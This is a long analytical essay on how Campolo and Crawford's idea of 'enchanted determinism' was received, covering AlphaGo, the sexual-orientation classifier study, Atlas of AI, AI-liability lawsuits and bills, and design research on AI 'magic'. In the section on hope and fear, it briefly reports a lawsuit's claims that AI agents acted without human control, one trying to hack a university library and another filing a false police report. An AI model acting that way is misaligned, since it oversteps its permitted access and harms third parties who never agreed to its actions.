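# The reception of Campolo and Crawford's "enchanted determinism" in writing about AI

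## What did Campolo and Crawford mean by "enchanted determinism"?

Enchanted determinism is a way of talking about artificial intelligence (AI) that presents deep learning as impossible to explain yet reliable at predicting things about people. Deep learning is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks to find patterns in large datasets. The term comes from Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford's 2020 article *Enchanted Determinism*, published in *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*. The journal covers science and technology studies, the study of how people make science and technology and how both affect society.

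Campolo was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Chicago and had been a research assistant at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Crawford had co-founded the institute at New York University, where she was a research professor, and was also a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. She restated the idea a year later in her book *Atlas of AI*. Both work in what scholars now call critical AI studies, which is humanities and social science research on the power relations, labour and classifications involved in AI and the resources it uses.

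Campolo and Crawford call enchanted determinism a discourse, meaning a shared way of talking about something that shapes what people think and do about it. People who talk this way treat deep learning as "magical, outside the scope of present scientific knowledge", and also as deterministic, in that its patterns supposedly give access to people's identities, emotions and character. By "determinism", Campolo and Crawford mostly mean that a system's output comes to settle who somebody is, and a court, hospital or lender acts on it without any political or civic process in which that person could have a say. This is narrower than the philosophical view that prior causes fix every event, and narrower than technological determinism, the view that technology itself, rather than people and institutions, drives social change.

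### From alchemy to "a kind of magic"

The article opens with a quarrel from 1961. John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 conference that launched AI as a field, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that no real line divides human tasks from machine tasks, and that some tasks would just take longer to formalise. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus objected in writing and compared researchers like McCarthy to alchemists trying to make gold. Hubert Dreyfus, who meant the comparison as an insult, expanded it in a 1965 report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". He argued that alchemists also had early successes, which gave them a reason to carry on without facing the problems in their ideas.

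Half a century later, AI researchers were making the comparison themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in an interview published in 2018 that deep learning was to a large extent "still a kind of magic", because nobody could say why a network learns so readily to make good predictions from images or speech. François Chollet of Google complained that researchers relied on "folklore and magic spells" to adjust their algorithms, and his Google colleague Ali Rahimi revived the comparison to "alchemy".

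Chollet and Rahimi were arguably trying to dispel the enchantment, since a researcher who calls the field alchemy is usually asking for better theory. Campolo and Crawford accept that some of this talk is critical, but they count it as part of the same discourse because they are interested in how far the talk of magic travels, from experts to critics to the public. They answer "Perhaps" to the suggestion that theory will soon catch up, and add that the talk has its effects in the meantime. That is a fair answer about effects, although the article contains no study of how readers or users respond to such language.

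### Disenchantment, and why deep learning fits it badly

Their theory comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. Disenchantment (*Entzauberung*, or "de-magification") is Weber's thesis that modern people no longer believe in mysterious forces and think everything can, in principle, be mastered by calculation. Most people who ride in a lift, for example, could not explain its motor, but they assume that somebody can. Weber also associated disenchantment with a loss of shared meaning.

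Deep learning seems to continue an existing trend by extending calculation into bail decisions, credit and policing, and its advocates promise more accurate and less biased judgments than humans make. But the experts who supposedly can explain these systems admit that they are puzzled too.

A face recognition network gives an idea of why. Researchers train it on a large set of photographs without specifying what a nose looks like. Its early layers come to respond to small recurring patterns of pixels, and later layers combine these into patterns that cover more and more of the face. The researchers tune the network and then test it on faces not in the training set. The finished model may recognise people very well without relying on anything a human would call an eye or a mouth.

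So researchers have a system that works but no satisfying account of why. Campolo and Crawford quote technical papers that open by describing astounding results and then the lack of a theory to explain them. Very large datasets add to the temptation to do without an explanation, since some proponents argue that a useful correlation is enough and the search for causes can wait. When accuracy takes the place of explanation, Campolo and Crawford call the result enchantment, which in this debate means treating a technology as mysterious, magical or superhuman.

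Campolo and Crawford draw a political conclusion from this, summed up in their subtitle, "Power without Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence". If nobody understands a system, its makers can answer a complaint about harm with "how could we have known?". The people it classifies find its decisions hard to dispute, because the decisions come without reasons and any doubt can be answered by citing the system's accuracy. The mystery also draws attention away from ordinary choices about data, categories and commercial purpose. This is mystification, which means describing a system in ways that hide how it works, who made it and whom it serves.

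Critics of Weber's thesis Jane Bennett, in *The Enchantment of Modern Life* (2001), and Jason Josephson-Storm, in *The Myth of Disenchantment* (2017), suggest that the modern world was never disenchanted. If they are right, magical talk about neural networks is no paradox, because enchantment never stopped. Campolo and Crawford reply in a footnote that they take no side on this question. They want to know when and why themes of enchantment return, and how particular technologies upset people's ideas of cause and control.

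The reply is adequate for a study of how people talk, because such a study needs only a widespread expectation that experts can explain their machines, and that expectation can exist in a world full of magic. But Campolo and Crawford do not keep to it throughout. Later in the article they write of applying deep learning in "the disenchanted world that Weber diagnosed", which assumes the disenchantment that the footnote leaves open.

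### How it differs from hype

AI hype means exaggerated claims about what AI does or will soon do. Campolo and Crawford agree that talk of magic contributes to it, and they credit earlier scholars with showing how businesses profit from associating AI with magic. But they write that their own concept, enchanted determinism, operates when systems succeed, at least by "the narrow engineering criteria selected by their creators".

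Critics can counter hype by showing that a product does not work, but this does nothing against enchanted determinism. A better score may even strengthen it, since people demand reasons less as predictions improve. Critics have to ask instead who chose the measure of success and what it leaves out. In practice, hype and enchanted determinism overlap, as the article's main example shows.

### Go, and a panda

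AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, as Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond*. A reporter for *Wired* found the move beautiful and saw "moments of genius" in the machine. Lee said he was speechless. On Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, he says he had thought of the program as a mere machine calculating probabilities until this move changed his mind. His three-sentence account moves from calculation to creativity, which makes it a very good example of what Campolo and Crawford describe. Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, still writes of the move's "creative spark".

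Campolo and Crawford contrast this with a plain description of the program as mathematical optimisation on a huge scale. Their description contains some mistakes. They date the match to 2015, the year AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, but it took place in March 2016. They also conflate two later programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. More seriously, they write that AlphaGo analysed "every possible move", which it did not. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, explain that exhaustive search is infeasible because a Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 250 to the power of 150 sequences. One network therefore proposes promising moves, so that the program can ignore most of the others, and another estimates the likely winner from a position, so that the program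 need not play every line to its end.

The wrong date is trivial, but the error about search matters more, because a program that checked every possibility would leave little to explain. AlphaGo relied on learned estimates of which moves were worth considering, and nobody can simply read those estimates off the network. So even though the engineers had published the overall design, there was a real puzzle behind the talk of genius.

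A Go program also doesn't predict anything about people. In this case, Campolo and Crawford find determinism in the game's fixed rules and outcomes, which is a looser use of the term than their own definition. The example illustrates enchantment well but hardly illustrates the rest of the concept.

Campolo and Crawford next discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong. In the best-known one, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint, carefully computed pattern to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to humans, but the network classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Campolo and Crawford see this as a more troubling side of the same opacity. A model can label its test images correctly without any real grasp of the task, and an attacker might exploit that gap to make a self-driving car misread a stop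 sign. In the passage they quote, however, the three researchers already attribute the failure to the network's linear responses, which are overconfident on inputs unlike its training data.

### What "81%" means

The article's main example, Wang and Kosinski's *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), brings both halves of the concept together. Wang and Kosinski took photographs from a US dating website where users had stated their orientation. Crowd workers checked the images, and Wang and Kosinski kept only white faces, two genders and two orientations. An existing face recognition network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a standard statistical model (logistic regression) used these numbers to classify people as gay or straight. The model's headline scores were 81% for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges.

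Campolo and Crawford report that the networks could "correctly identify" sexuality 81% of the time for men. The 81% is the share of randomly chosen pairs of one gay man and one straight man in which the model gave the gay man the higher score, not the share of men it labelled correctly. This measure is called the AUC, for "area under the curve", and random guessing would give 50%. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, itself a critical paper, makes the same mistake by giving 81% and 71% as plain accuracy scores.

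The distinction matters because the world does not come in neat pairs. Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, work through a group of 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay. They use their stronger result, a pair score of 91%, which required five photographs of each man. The outcome depends on how many of the highest-scoring men one decides to label as gay:

| Men labelled gay | Of these, gay | Of these, straight | Gay men missed |
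|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 61 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 47 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 23 |

Of the 100 men in the model's largest selection, 53 are straight. The model also misses 23 gay men, so it gets 76 men out of 1,000 wrong, slightly more than the 70 that a rule labeling everybody straight gets wrong. These figures are for the version that uses five photographs. For a pair score of 81%, a rough calculation (assuming that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width) gives only about 30 gay men in the top 100.

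Kosinski and Wang correctly reply that raw accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much smaller than the other. Nine correct names out of ten is about 13 times better than chance, and a police force in a country that punishes homosexuality might want only the names at the top of the list. So the correction makes the model less impressive at classifying people in general, but it doesn't make the model safe. It also supports Campolo and Crawford's argument more than they realized, because people had taken a percentage as evidence of an ability the model did not have, and Campolo and Crawford repeated that percentage themselves.

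Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces hold more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and they called their findings consistent with a theory about hormones before birth. Campolo and Crawford object that this consistency is treated as evidence, and that some of the papers cited for the theory are far more cautious about it. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a more ordinary explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, after surveying 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. For pairs of women, one of them lesbian, a rule based on eyeshadow alone guessed right 63% of the time. Seven yes/no questions about things like makeup, hair length and glasses reached 70%, compared with the network's 71%. They also suspected that the apparent differences in jaw and forehead came from the angle at which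 people hold the camera.

Kosinski and Wang counter that the model did about as well on Facebook pictures. But people choose those pictures too, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out, so the test does not separate bone structure from self-presentation. Wang and Kosinski also described the features the model used, including grooming, and offered an explanation, though the hormonal part of it is probably poor. The study is therefore a clearer example of calling AI "superhuman" than of treating it as mysterious.

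The size of the effect remains uncertain. Kosinski and Wang list two successful replications on independently collected data, Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) and a paper by Dawei Wang (2022). But in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman published an anonymous reanalysis of the original study's shared data in which every pair score fell below 57% once the analysts had reshuffled the records. This is weaker evidence than the replications, because Gelman had not checked the reanalysis and the shared files contain noise added to protect privacy. Gelman's own objection, made with Mattson and Simpson in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (2018), was that such studies aim for precision by removing the social context that gives what they measure its meaning. Campolo and Crawford made a similar argument two years later.

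### Would explanation break the spell?

In 2020 Campolo and Crawford admired interpretability research, which tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs, but doubted that it would be enough to counter enchanted determinism. They discuss saliency masks, which mark the parts of an input that most influenced a classification, and feature visualization, which produces pictures of what a network has learned to detect. The features that matter most to a machine might still mean little to a human. The explanations also come after the prediction, and possibly after the harm. The field also had not agreed on what an explanation is.

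Some of these doubts reflect the methods of the time, which later researchers have taken much further. Another would remain however good the methods became. Campolo and Crawford ask "interpretability for whom?", since an engineer repairing a network and a defendant facing its prediction need to know different things. They mention a system that predicts whether a crime was "gang-related", and warn that police gang databases are notoriously inaccurate. A perfect account of how the network weighs its inputs would help the engineer, but the defendant would still need to find out how a name got into the database.

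## How did Atlas of AI change the idea?

Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, argues that AI is an extractive industry that takes minerals and energy from the earth, labour from poorly paid workers and data from almost everybody. Enchanted determinism takes up only a few pages of a concluding chapter, "Power", but Crawford changes the idea considerably there. She and Campolo had written about people who marvel at deep learning. In the book she adds people who fear it, and she wants readers to refuse some uses of AI altogether as well as ask who is responsible for them.

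### Two pictures of AI

Crawford opens the chapter by attacking "algorithmic exceptionalism", her name for the idea that machines capable of uncanny feats of computation must be smarter and more objective than the flawed humans who built them. She illustrates it with a DeepMind diagram of what AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, had learned about Go. She points out that the diagram shows only an abstract system of rules with apparently otherworldly skill, and leaves out the machines, workers, investment and carbon emissions behind it. She thinks a game became an emblem of modern AI because games, unlike everyday life, have fixed limits and a clear winner.

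Crawford contrasts the diagram with the blueprint of the first data centre that Google owned and operated, in The Dalles, Oregon. The blueprint shows three buildings of 68,680 square feet each, which by a 2008 estimate would use enough energy for 82,000 homes. Google's lobbyists negotiated with local officials for six months and won tax exemptions, guaranteed cheap energy and the use of a fibre-optic ring that the city had built. Crawford concedes that the blueprint is also a partial account, since it omits the political deals and most of the environmental impact.

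The contrast works well, although it is a little unfair to the Go diagram, which DeepMind drew to show what the program had learned. The sewer pipes at The Dalles don't explain why AlphaGo Zero plays one move rather than another. Campolo and Crawford mentioned the "large and expensive computing infrastructure" behind such programs only in passing in their 2020 article, but in the book this infrastructure is half of what the talk of magic conceals.

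### Article and book compared

| | Article (2020) | Book (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Deep learning | AI systems generally, with deep learning as the extreme case |
| Enchanted because | outside "present scientific knowledge" | "beyond the known world" |
| Deterministic because | patterns seem to reveal identity, emotion and character | patterns apply "with predictive certainty to everyday life" |
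| The two strands | claims of accuracy, and claims that nobody can explain the system | faith in AI, and fear of it |
| Main theorist | Max Weber | the anthropologist F. G. Bailey |
| Remedy | ask whose interests the talk serves and who is responsible | ask why anyone should use AI, and refuse some uses |

Dropping the word "present" matters because the 2020 wording allowed that a better theory could, at least in principle, end the mystery. Stuart Russell called deep learning "a kind of magic", but in the same interview he said that researchers were beginning to understand it. The phrase "beyond the known world" fits a mystical view of deep learning better than it fits his.

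The book is also less clear about what the term refers to. Crawford first describes how machine learning flattens a complicated world into clean signal to make predictions, and then writes that "Alex Campolo and I call this enchanted determinism". Read literally, "this" is the flattening, which is something engineers do to data. In the article, the term meant a way of talking. The rest of Crawford's sentence is about how people see AI systems, so she probably compressed two parts of the article into one paragraph. But some readers took her literally. In *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, a review for *boundary 2 online*, Jansen and Pooley write that she and Campolo described "AI's epistemological flattening of complexity" as enchanted determinism. The difference matters in practice because a researcher would study talk by reading interviews and press releases, but flattening by looking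 at datasets and labels.

The meaning of "determinism" also changes. Later in the chapter, Crawford writes that AI systems become deterministic when people take proxies for the truth and apply fixed labels to things that change, as when a program predicts someone's sexuality from a photograph. This is close to the article's use of the word. In the passage on hope and fear, however, she writes that the result is technological determinism, the separate idea that technology drives history. A risk score can determine whether a defendant goes home even if nobody believes that idea.

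Atlas of AI omits Weber and the puzzle of how such calculating machines came to seem magical. Crawford relies instead on Bailey, who observed that people in public settings often obscure a thing by mystifying it, in order to argue that it is inevitable. Her argument is simpler as a result and no longer depends on whether the modern world was ever disenchanted. She also improves on the article's mistaken account of search, without mentioning the change, by writing that AlphaGo Zero evaluates "more than a thousand options per move".

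### Are hope and fear twins?

Crawford's largest addition is the claim that enchanted determinism has two strands that mirror each other. Utopians offer computation as the solution to any problem, while dystopians blame algorithms for bad outcomes "as though they are independent agents", without looking at the circumstances in which people build and use them. At the extreme, dystopians fear a superintelligence that might dominate or destroy humanity. Crawford calls the two views "metaphysical twins" because each "locates power solely within technology itself". She argues that both let people ignore austerity, racial inequality and the exploitation of workers.

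None of this was in the article. Campolo and Crawford had set out to explain a mood of optimism, and they thanked three people from a conference on techno-optimism for their feedback.

There is a good case for the comparison. People who expect AI to cure every disease and people who expect it to kill everyone agree that it is the most important thing happening, and neither group has much reason to look into lithium mining. Sometimes the same person holds both views. In 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and that great companies would come along in the meantime. The remark appears in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which that organisation and three other nonprofits filed in San Francisco that November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI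 and SpaceX's AI companies.

The same complaint is also the best evidence against Crawford. The plaintiffs fear catastrophe. They cite the companies' own warnings about cyberattacks, bioweapons and human extinction, and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also describe AI agents acting without human control, including one that tried to hack a university's digital library and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. That sounds like the dystopian strand, but the plaintiffs blame the companies rather than the agents, and are asking a court to stop the companies.

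Campolo and Crawford had feared that the mystery would give makers an excuse, but the plaintiffs also use it to hold the companies responsible. They call the systems "black boxes" and argue that the companies knew they did not understand what they were building and said so in public. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint also objects that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Crawford makes much the same objection when she attacks the "dogma of inevitability". So the plaintiffs, who ought to belong to her dystopian strand, have arrived at something very like her remedy.

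Congress has seen a similar demand. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of what became a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Neither the draft nor the suit invokes enchanted determinism, so they can serve as tests of Crawford's claim but aren't part of its reception. The draft is the weaker test, because a legislator can want developers to pay for damage without worrying about superintelligence.

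In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) describes a similar proposal, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for liability rules in Europe with a member of the European Parliament and with the Future of Life Institute, the group that asked laboratories in a 2023 open letter to pause their largest AI experiments.

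Crawford could answer that the plaintiffs blame the right people but still see AI much as its sellers do. They accept the companies' forecasts of superhuman power and open their case with runaway agents and extinction. That opening leaves out miners, data labellers and people misjudged by a classifier. I would not give this much weight, because lawyers choose the harms that suit their case, and one of the plaintiffs, Public Citizen, also campaigns on other harms. The website that carries its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also has an article on how competition over AI is harming the planet.

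The twins claim also fits badly with the definition of enchanted determinism, which combines mystery with trust in a system's predictions. People who fear superintelligence accept the mystery, but many of them are afraid because they don't trust the systems to behave predictably. The plaintiffs, for instance, argue that the models do not consistently do what their makers intend. Such fear counts as enchanted determinism only if "determinism" means technological determinism, the meaning Crawford added in the book.

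### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Crawford also makes a claim about attention that experiments can test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested what they call the "distraction hypothesis", the idea that warnings about human extinction make people care less about harms that AI is already causing. They do not use Crawford and Campolo's term, but they trace the worry about misdirected fears to a 2016 article by Crawford and Ryan Calo.

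They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

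The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

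One result slightly favored Crawford's view. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, perhaps because a biased hiring program seems minor compared with human extinction. After correction, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the difference was in the opposite direction and too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and Gilardi fairly conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

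The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the distraction claim as simply false. The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading five headlines, whereas Crawford was writing about public debate. A person can still rate bias as a serious problem while newspapers and legislatures spend their time on extinction. Also, the immediate harms Hoes and Gilardi emphasise include bias, misinformation and job losses, while much of Crawford's book is about mines, energy and the labour behind AI. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Gilardi drew the more modest conclusion that the discussion should not be "either-or".

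Warnings of extinction may not even hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They support this with message tests on 1,063 people. If they are right, the dystopian twin does little to distract people, at least outside AI policy circles.

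### From responsibility to refusal

Campolo and Crawford ended their article by telling readers to ask whose interests enchanted determinism serves and who will be responsible for a system's effects. Crawford no longer thinks this is enough. She argues that people who assume AI will spread whatever they do can only fix problems afterwards, by cleaning datasets, strengthening privacy laws or setting up ethics boards. She proposes a "politics of refusal", in which people first ask why anyone should use AI for a given purpose. Her examples are places that have dismantled predictive policing or banned facial recognition, and protests against algorithmic grading. She admits that these victories are minor and local.

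Crawford also doubts that AI can be put to better use. She compares democratising it to "democratizing weapons manufacturing in the service of peace", and quotes Audre Lorde's line that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house. *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a review by a doctoral student and social work educator for the academic network HASTAC, finds this part of the chapter weakest. The reviewer complains that Crawford calls for resistance "without much of a program, a strategy, or a point". For example, Crawford says that movements for labour, climate and data justice are strongest when united, but offers little idea of how to unite them. The reviewer would rather put AI to better use, and mentions the European Union's AI Act and projects for publicly governed AI.

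The complaint is mostly fair. Crawford gives examples, but she offers no test for deciding which uses to refuse, and she does not say who should decide when the people affected disagree. In a 2021 interview with MIT Technology Review, she accepted that policymakers have a role and added that activists and affected communities need one too, because the problem calls for collective action. That identifies who should be involved but still provides no criterion. Refusal also comes too late for some people. A defendant already kept in jail because of a risk score needs someone to take responsibility for the score, so the article's plainer question about responsibility is more useful in that case.

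Jansen and Pooley reviewed the book together with Frank Pasquale's *New Laws of Robotics*, and they call Pasquale the reformist and Crawford the more radical. Pasquale wants law and professional expertise to keep AI under human control. Jansen and Pooley warn against exaggerating the difference, which they attribute more to the books' scope and audience than to any real disagreement.

### What readers made of it, and whom they credited

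The HASTAC reviewer applies the twins passage to "doomers" and "accelerationists", newer names for people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up. The reviewer also refers to the course on which "AI's enchanted determinism" leads humanity. By this point the term means something close to technological determinism, and the predictions about people have nearly disappeared. Jansen and Pooley change the passage differently. They write that enchanted determinism tends to put AI beyond the critique of utopians and dystopians alike, whereas in Crawford's account utopians and dystopians sustain it.

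Other reviewers took up the argument about superintelligence without using the term "enchanted determinism". In AI and Faith's *Review of Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI*, David Zvi Kalman reads Crawford as rejecting the idea of a coming technological apocalypse, whether people look forward to it or dread it. Scripps College's *Michael Spezio Reviews New Book on Artificial Intelligence in Science Magazine* quotes Spezio's view that the danger lies in AI as it is now, not in "a hypothetical future superintelligence". These reviews show that the book's argument spread, but not that the concept of enchanted determinism spread with it.

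Readers who do use the term often credit only one of its two authors. The HASTAC reviewer credits only Crawford, despite quoting the definition from a sentence in which Crawford names Campolo. One set of online reading notes drops the words "and I", which leaves Campolo as the sole inventor. Jansen and Pooley name both, but a note oddly describes Campolo, the article's first author, as Crawford's research assistant.

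Crawford continued to share credit for the term. In *Mining More Than Data*, Parsons (2021) reports on a May 2021 event at the Computer History Museum where Crawford defined it, and attributes it to both Campolo and Crawford. In Parsons's summary, marketing makes AI seem magical and otherworldly, yet people are supposed to trust it with decisions about criminal justice, education and hiring. This summary is much closer to the article than to the book, and it omits the twins.

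## Who has used the concept, and what have they added?

Scholars in design research, international law, the philosophy of technology and the study of metaphor have used the concept of enchanted determinism, and they tend to cite the 2020 article. The two most detailed uses, a conference paper on product design and a philosophical essay on uncertainty, both cite the article but not *Atlas of AI*. They take up the puzzle about deep learning but not Crawford's later argument about hope and fear, and they discuss enchantment much more than determinism.

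### Fifty-two student projects

In *(Un)making AI Magic* (2024), presented at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, Lupetti and Murray-Rust examine how designers make AI products feel more or less magical. Magical language was already common in AI by then. People who wrote prompts for language models spoke of "spellcasting", and Runway advertised "AI Magic Tools". Like Campolo and Crawford, Lupetti and Murray-Rust worry that such language hides how systems work and what harm they do. But they also teach design, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and they wanted an answer that designers could use.

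Their main concept is a product's "magical aura". They take it from the anthropologist Alfred Gell, who argued that technology enchants people when they know only part of how it works. The aura therefore depends on what the observer knows. A thermostat that warms the house before anyone asks seems more magical to a visitor than to the engineer who programmed it. Designers can exploit the visitor's ignorance or reduce it.

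Lupetti and Murray-Rust drew four principles from earlier writing on magic and design, two that strengthen the aura and two that weaken it. Lupetti then sorted 52 student projects from the 2022 and 2023 editions of a 20-week course. Many projects did not fit, so Lupetti added three more principles, and Murray-Rust checked the result.

| Principle | Projects | Effect on the aura | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
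| Apply stage magic principles | 18 | Strengthens it | A car opens its rear door when the owner arrives with shopping |
| Summon AI as a supernatural entity | 15 | Strengthens it | A system follows a therapy session and generates positive images for the client |
| Apply magic metaphors | 4 | Strengthens it | A hotel lantern, modelled on a device from Harry Potter, seems to move light from lamp to lamp |
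| Manifest mechanisms | 3 | Weakens it | A health mirror has a second set of controls on the back, for a hidden person |
| Materialise beliefs | 1 | Weakens it | A newspaper rewrites its articles when the reader turns a dial to another political standpoint |
| Play with AI | 1 | Weakens and restores it by turns | Owners train a coffee maker, a toothbrush and a blender to respond to personal sounds |
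| Presume AI | 4 | No fixed effect | A surfer's leash collects data on water quality, and something unspecified processes it |

The numbers add up to 46 projects. Lupetti and Murray-Rust excluded five more that did not engage with AI, which makes 51 and leaves one unaccounted for. They were not trying to measure anything, and the discrepancy does not affect their categories. Still, 37 of the 46 projects strengthen the aura and only four clearly weaken it. Lupetti and Murray-Rust suggest that either the students lacked critical distance or the course itself steered them that way, but we cannot tell which is right from the projects alone.

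The students who treated AI as supernatural often worked less with the actual technology than the others did. Many relied on storytelling and on the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person secretly does what the machine appears to do. Lupetti and Murray-Rust point out that the sceptical students often engaged with AI more deeply, even though one might expect fascination to make students explore it.

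The Delft classroom doesn't fit Campolo and Crawford's account very well. They describe enchantment as beginning when a network succeeds and nobody can say why, but in the classroom it flourished even though there was sometimes hardly a working system to explain, which is closer to ordinary hype.

The projects that weaken the aura fit the article better. One of them, *Ready for your tea?*, has a screen on the back that shows users their data and how the product nudges them on behalf of industry. Users can see whom the product serves, though they learn nothing about the inside of a neural network. Whom it serves is the question Campolo and Crawford wanted people to ask, and interpretability research would not have answered it.

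### Can enchantment be honest?

Lupetti and Murray-Rust would keep some enchantment. They borrow an argument from the AI researchers Noel and Amanda Sharkey, who observe that cartoon animators don't need to persuade anyone that their characters really think, because the audience plays along. A designer could likewise create an illusion of intelligence while being truthful about what the product can do and about wanting to create the illusion.

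The talking-to-appliances project shows how this might work. Its coffee maker has a dial for choosing a category, a button for recording sounds and a switch between training and use. People who train it learn roughly what a classifier does and where it fails, and can then enjoy acting as if the machine understood a private language. Magic also helped some of the students design. The hotel lantern team, for example, used the Harry Potter device to agree on how the whole system should behave.

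Lupetti and Murray-Rust turn each principle into a "what if?" question and a "why?" question to help designers decide how much magic they want. They try this on a desk heater, asking what would happen if it had supernatural powers and could see people through walls, and why a heater should be able to do that. A magic metaphor leads to the more useful idea that a heater modelled on a phoenix could burn all its data about its user each time it switched off.

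The theatre comparison is weak on consent, because people who watch a conjuror have agreed to be fooled. Williams, in *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic…*, complains that the magic of AI works on people without their knowledge or agreement, and calls magic of that kind "a curse". Williams neither uses Campolo and Crawford's term nor cites their article, so this working paper is a parallel argument rather than part of the concept's reception. But the argument shows the limit of honest enchantment. Unlike a hotel guest enjoying a lantern that seems to throw light across the room, an applicant whom a lender's model has scored as a bad risk has no performance to enjoy and no way to leave.

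Most of the Delft projects are things people would choose to use, so Lupetti and Murray-Rust can defend a little magic without contradicting Campolo and Crawford. The therapy project is harder to defend this way because its designers assumed that AI can understand a client's struggles and judge what a better alternative would look like. The project combines mystery with a claim to know somebody's inner life, as the definition of enchanted determinism requires, and Lupetti and Murray-Rust rightly criticise the designers' assumption.

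They did not test any of this on users, and they call their taxonomy "generative and suggestive, rather than verified". For instance, they report that when one project combines enchanting and disenchanting principles, the disenchanting ones tend to outweigh the others, but this is the judgement of two teachers looking at their students' work. Somebody who used the health mirror might forget about the controls on the back.

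### A changed definition and a stray quotation

Lupetti and Murray-Rust quote Campolo and Crawford's definition twice, both times with wording that differs from the published article. Where Campolo and Crawford wrote of a discourse that presents "deep learning techniques" as magical, the quotation has "AI, and deep learning techniques especially", and it later replaces "deep learning systems" with "AI algorithms". It also adds a "thus", which suggests that the techniques lie outside science because people present them as magical, whereas the original puts the two descriptions side by side.

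The wider subject is more misleading than the "thus," which does little harm. The article's puzzle is about systems that even their makers cannot explain, but an AI algorithm can be a short list of rules that anyone can read. Crawford herself widened the subject later, in *Atlas of AI*, but readers who know the definition only from the CHI paper will think she and Campolo had done so from the start.

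The paper also credits Campolo and Crawford with a long passage about the "cloak of impenetrability" that surrounds technology, but nothing like it appears in their published article. According to the passage, the dominant story of technology as enchantment exploits people's real difficulty in grasping what machines do.

The most likely source of the stray passage is the design theorist Betti Marenko. In *Hybrid Animism* (2021), she rejects "the notion of technology as enchantment, with its in-built mystification", and the passage is very close to this in phrasing and subject. Lupetti and Murray-Rust cite her essay alongside Campolo and Crawford's article in the sentence just before the quotation, so they may have attached the wrong reference number. This evidence is circumstantial, and the shared phrase does not prove that Marenko wrote the rest of the passage.

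A third error affects the argument more. Lupetti and Murray-Rust write that Campolo and Crawford build on Jane Bennett's account of enchantment. Campolo and Crawford cite Bennett in a footnote on the meaning of *disenchantment*, but they distance themselves from her view that the modern world never lost its magic, and they take their main theory from Weber.

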